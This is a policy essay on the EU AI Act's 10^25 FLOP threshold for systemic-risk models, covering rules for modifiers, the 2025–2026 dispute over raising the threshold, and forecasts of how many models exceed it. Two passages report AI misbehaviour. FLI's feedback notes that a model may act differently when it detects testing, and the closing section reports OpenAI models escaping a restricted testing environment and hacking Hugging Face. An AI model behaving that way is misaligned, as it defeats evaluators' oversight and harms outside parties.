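Under the April proposal, the second company is a provider because its modification used 900 times the threshold of 3.3 × 10^21 FLOP. The original model and the modification together used 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties under the rule on combined compute. If it could not reasonably have known the original's compute, it would have only the ordinary duties for its modification.

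Under the July guidelines, the threshold for becoming a provider is a third of the original model's 8 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.7 × 10^24. The company's modification used more than that, so the company is again a provider. The rule for modified systemic-risk models does not apply, because the original was not a systemic-risk model. But the European Commission also requires a provider that builds on existing weights to count the compute used to train them. The modified model's total is therefore still 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Act's ordinary presumption classifies it as a systemic-risk model.

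The result is the same, but a slightly smaller modification leads to a different one:

| Compute for the modification | Total | April proposal | July guidelines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | Provider, ordinary duties | Not a provider |
| 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.05 × 10^25 | Provider, systemic-risk duties | Not a provider |
| 3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^25 | Provider, systemic-risk duties | Provider, systemic-risk duties |

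In the middle row, the finished model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, but under the July criterion the company that did the extra training is not its provider. The original developer isn't responsible for that training either, unless the other company did it on the developer's behalf. This can happen whenever the original model used between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, because a third more compute can take any model in that range past the threshold. The exemption makes sense for Microsoft's example of a minor change to a model just under the threshold, but it also covers modifications of more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which are not minor.

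Estimating compute adds some further uncertainty. The Commission accepts a 30% error margin, and 3 × 10^24 FLOP is only 12.5% above the one-third threshold, so two careful companies in the same position could reach different conclusions about whether they are providers.

In the middle row's case, the Commission could still treat a company below the line as a provider if its modification made the model much more dangerous. The underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. But the company would have little reason to expect to be treated as a provider, so it would probably not notify the Commission.

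## The dispute over raising the threshold, 2025 to 2026

Microsoft wanted the threshold raised to 10^26, but the July 2025 guidelines could not raise it because the 10^25 figure is part of the Act and guidelines only interpret the Act. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation only by adopting a delegated act. France and Germany wanted a higher number and some prominent researchers supported a revision, but as of December 2026 the threshold appears unchanged since the law entered into force.

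### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51(3), as published on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators, "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". "Shall" makes this a duty, but there is no deadline and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

Article 51(3) gives two examples of relevant developments, algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware, which can support opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because cheaper training runs let more companies cross the threshold with models that are well behind the best.

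Under Article 97, the Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts a delegated act and sends it to the Parliament and the Council. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. Either can block the act by objecting, but neither can rewrite it. A new threshold therefore takes at least three months to come into force, unless both say early that they will not object.

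Guidelines don't go through this procedure, so the Commission could replace its test for modifiers between April and July 2025 without anyone's permission. A designation puts one model in the stricter class without changing the threshold for others. News coverage sometimes confuses these powers. The July guidelines contain general criteria and do not designate any model, but Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) described them as help for models that the Commission "has determined have systemic risks".

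### The Commission's plans for an update

In the summer of 2025 the Commission seemed to be preparing to change the threshold. Luca Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported for the news service MLex that the Commission would brief member states on its plan at an 18 September meeting of the AI Board, where they coordinate their work on the Act. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Providers can already rebut the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted an easier or clearer procedure. They may not have wanted as high a threshold as the two governments did.

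According to Bertuzzi, the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider simplification of EU digital law. One likely reason is that a delegated act would have limited the debate to the number, while a bill would have allowed the Parliament and the Council to rewrite all of Article 51.

In an internal document from February 2026, the Commission put off several implementing rules, including the criteria for designating systemic-risk models (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*). These criteria may not include the 10^25 threshold, because Article 52 lets the Commission update the criteria in Annex XIII by a separate delegated act. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to and tens of models looked likely to cross the threshold within months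 (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

The Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 51, and no delegated act had changed the threshold when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026. The threshold is very probably still 10^25 FLOP in December. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, attributes the 2026 amendments to the Omnibus. A delegated act adopted after early September would normally still be in its objection period.

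The Commission is therefore enforcing the law with the original 10^25 FLOP threshold. It can fine GPAI providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

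### How many models are above the threshold

The Future of Life Institute's April 2025 figure of 11 is an estimate of providers, several of which had more than one model above 10^25 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), which uses data from the research group Epoch AI, reports about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP that month and two above 10^26.

Epoch AI's own list contains 33 models from 12 developers, plus another 22 models that it thinks are below the threshold but can't confidently rule out. The newest models on the list date from mid-2025, so the current total must be higher. Many of the estimates are rough. When a developer had published too little information, Epoch AI often inferred a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average for models whose compute was known. Epoch AI used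 this method to estimate Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the model could easily be on either side of the threshold.

Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028 and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26, both with 90% confidence. They assumed that the compute available for AI would grow about fourfold a year and that developers would use 30 to 40% of it to train models for release. They divided that compute among larger and smaller models following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds* (2025) covers only notable models, such as highly cited or widely used ones, and counts all versions built on the same training run as one model.

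| Date | Source | What it counts | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Providers | 11 | No figure |
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI | Known models | 33, possibly up to 55 | At least 2 |
| Start of 2027 (forecast) | Epoch AI | Notable models | No figure | About 30 |
| End of 2028 (forecast) | Kumar and Manning | Released models | 103 to 306, median 165 | 45 to 148, median 81 |
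| Start of 2030 (forecast) | Epoch AI | Notable models | No figure | Over 200 |

The number of models with legal duties under the Act will be different. Kumar and Manning point out that some developers will never offer their models in the EU and that video generators may not count as general-purpose. But companies that modify existing models could add to the total.

If these forecasts are roughly right, raising the threshold to 10^26 would only delay the growth in the number of models above it. The median forecast for models above 10^26 at the end of 2028 is more than twice the number that Epoch AI listed above 10^25 in mid-2025. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

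### The case for 10^26

The most detailed argument for a higher threshold is in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The recommendations are the researchers' own, not the Commission's. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best for finding the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any given time, and that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year.

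A fixed threshold of 10^26 would meet their target only briefly. In Epoch AI's median forecast, about 10 notable models exceed it by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. Compute for leading models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets about a year and a half of growth. The regular reviews therefore matter more than the new number. They would also be demanding for the Commission, which does not seem to have completed any revision since 2024.

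The threshold could instead follow the largest training run automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of its compute. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would exceed such a threshold through 2028, which fits the target of 10 to 20. But Erben and colleagues warn that developers would struggle to plan around a moving figure, and that leading companies could choose what to disclose, and when, to shift it. This approach would also ignore gains from better algorithms.

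Much of the case for a higher threshold depends on how many models the AI Office can handle. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 by 2026, and expect that assessing each one may take substantial expertise. The Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised in FLI's *EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). If the unit still has about 40 people at the end of 2028, the median forecast implies about four models per person with a threshold of 10^25 and two with 10^26.

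These ratios make the problem look worse than it is. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate their own models, and the Office can choose which models to examine itself. It can also deal with several models from the same company together. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a 2025 paper by Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche for the Brussels think tank CERRE, predicts that the number of providers will remain manageable for the Office. Amazon and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported the project, but the paper gives only its authors' views, and this prediction doesn't help Microsoft's case for 10^26.

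The French and German argument about local companies applied to very few of them in mid-2025. The only EU developer on Epoch AI's list is the French company Mistral, with estimates of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for Mistral Large and 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2. A threshold of 10^26 would have freed both models from the presumption, but it would also have freed models from Mistral's American competitors, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Of the 25 models on the list with a compute estimate, 23 are below 10^26. The existing rebuttal procedure is better targeted because it exempts models one at a time, but it is less convenient for the provider.

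This argument will get stronger as hardware improves. Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet took an estimated 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The same amount of compute will be cheaper in future, so a fixed threshold will cover companies with much smaller budgets. Erben and colleagues are particularly concerned about research institutions and smaller developers.

### Capable models below the threshold

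Better algorithms create the opposite problem, because they allow capable models to fall below the threshold. The threshold ought to fall over time if the law should cover every model that can, say, help someone make a biological weapon, but it ought to rise with the largest training runs if the law should cover new capabilities when they first appear. Erben and colleagues leave this choice to policymakers, and I suspect much of the disagreement about the number stems from this choice.

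The Act's wording favours following the largest models, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced ones.

But a dangerous capability is still dangerous after a better model appears. Erben and colleagues reply that society can adapt, for example by using other AI models to help build defences. This is plausible for software vulnerabilities, because defenders can find and fix them with the same tools that attackers use. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because vaccines and other defences take much longer to produce and distribute. Erben and colleagues would still lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models as well as the efficient new ones.

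Some techniques weaken the link between compute and capability so much that no threshold would work well. One is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Meyers and colleagues argue that the small model may inherit the large one's risks while using far less compute. They read the Commission's guidelines as counting a distilled version as part of the original model only if the original provider makes it. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training that uses little compute. According to Erben and colleagues, DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on this stage. They saw no sign in 2025 that such methods had made compute uninformative, but accept that thresholds would stop working if that happened.

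Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to reconsider the role of compute, and mention the number of users as another simple measure. They argue that user numbers are easier to measure, harder to game and less dependent on how developers build their models. But the measure has serious drawbacks for extreme risks, because nobody can count a model's users before its release and a single user may be enough to cause a disaster. A provider can also limit its number of users, so the measure isn't obviously harder to game. It seems more useful as an addition to compute than as a replacement, and Annex XIII already includes it among the criteria for designating a model.

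The Commission can designate individual models below the threshold, which is the usual answer to the concern that a higher threshold would miss dangerous models. Erben and colleagues rely on this power when they say that the threshold need not be perfect. But in practice only compute triggers the duty to notify, so with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP the Commission itself would have to find a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and build the case for including it.

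Meyers and colleagues note that the Act makes it easier to add a model to the class than to remove one. They infer that lawmakers worried more about missing risky models than about including harmless ones. On that view, the Commission should not raise the threshold until it has another way to learn about models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Requiring notification at 10^25 and the full duties only at 10^26 would solve much of the problem, but the Act uses the same figure for both, so the change would probably need new legislation.

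### What FLI published during the dispute

In April 2026, the same month Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had made no commitment, FLI sent the Commission formal feedback on its draft rules for evaluating GPAI models. FLI asked for longer evaluations of models in the systemic-risk class but did not mention the compute threshold. It argued that evaluators need time to design more sophisticated tests, partly because a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. FLI also wanted the Commission to have access to models with and without safeguards, since safeguards can hide dangerous capabilities.

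These proposals would increase the work per model, which makes the AI Office's capacity more important. To ease the shortage of evaluators, FLI proposed training programmes and dedicated funding for independent evaluation organisations. It also proposed letting experts move straight from AI companies into evaluation work until August 2028, provided they had no current ties to any GPAI provider. FLI did not discuss whether classifying fewer models as systemic-risk would also ease the shortage.

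FLI's next formal submission on enforcement, *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), dates from November and deals with proceedings about AI systems, not the classification of models. FLI's newsletter has covered the threshold as news. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* reported that the AI Office had published answers to common questions, including how the threshold relates to systemic risk, but gave no opinion on the number.

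Eliška Andrš, a policy researcher at FLI, argued in the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (2026) that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases publicly. The issue had become pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Act generally exempts testing before release, so it was unclear whether the Commission could act, according to the New York Times article that Uuk summarised. Changing the compute threshold would not settle that question, because the Act imposes no duties for a model outside its scope, however much compute the developer used.
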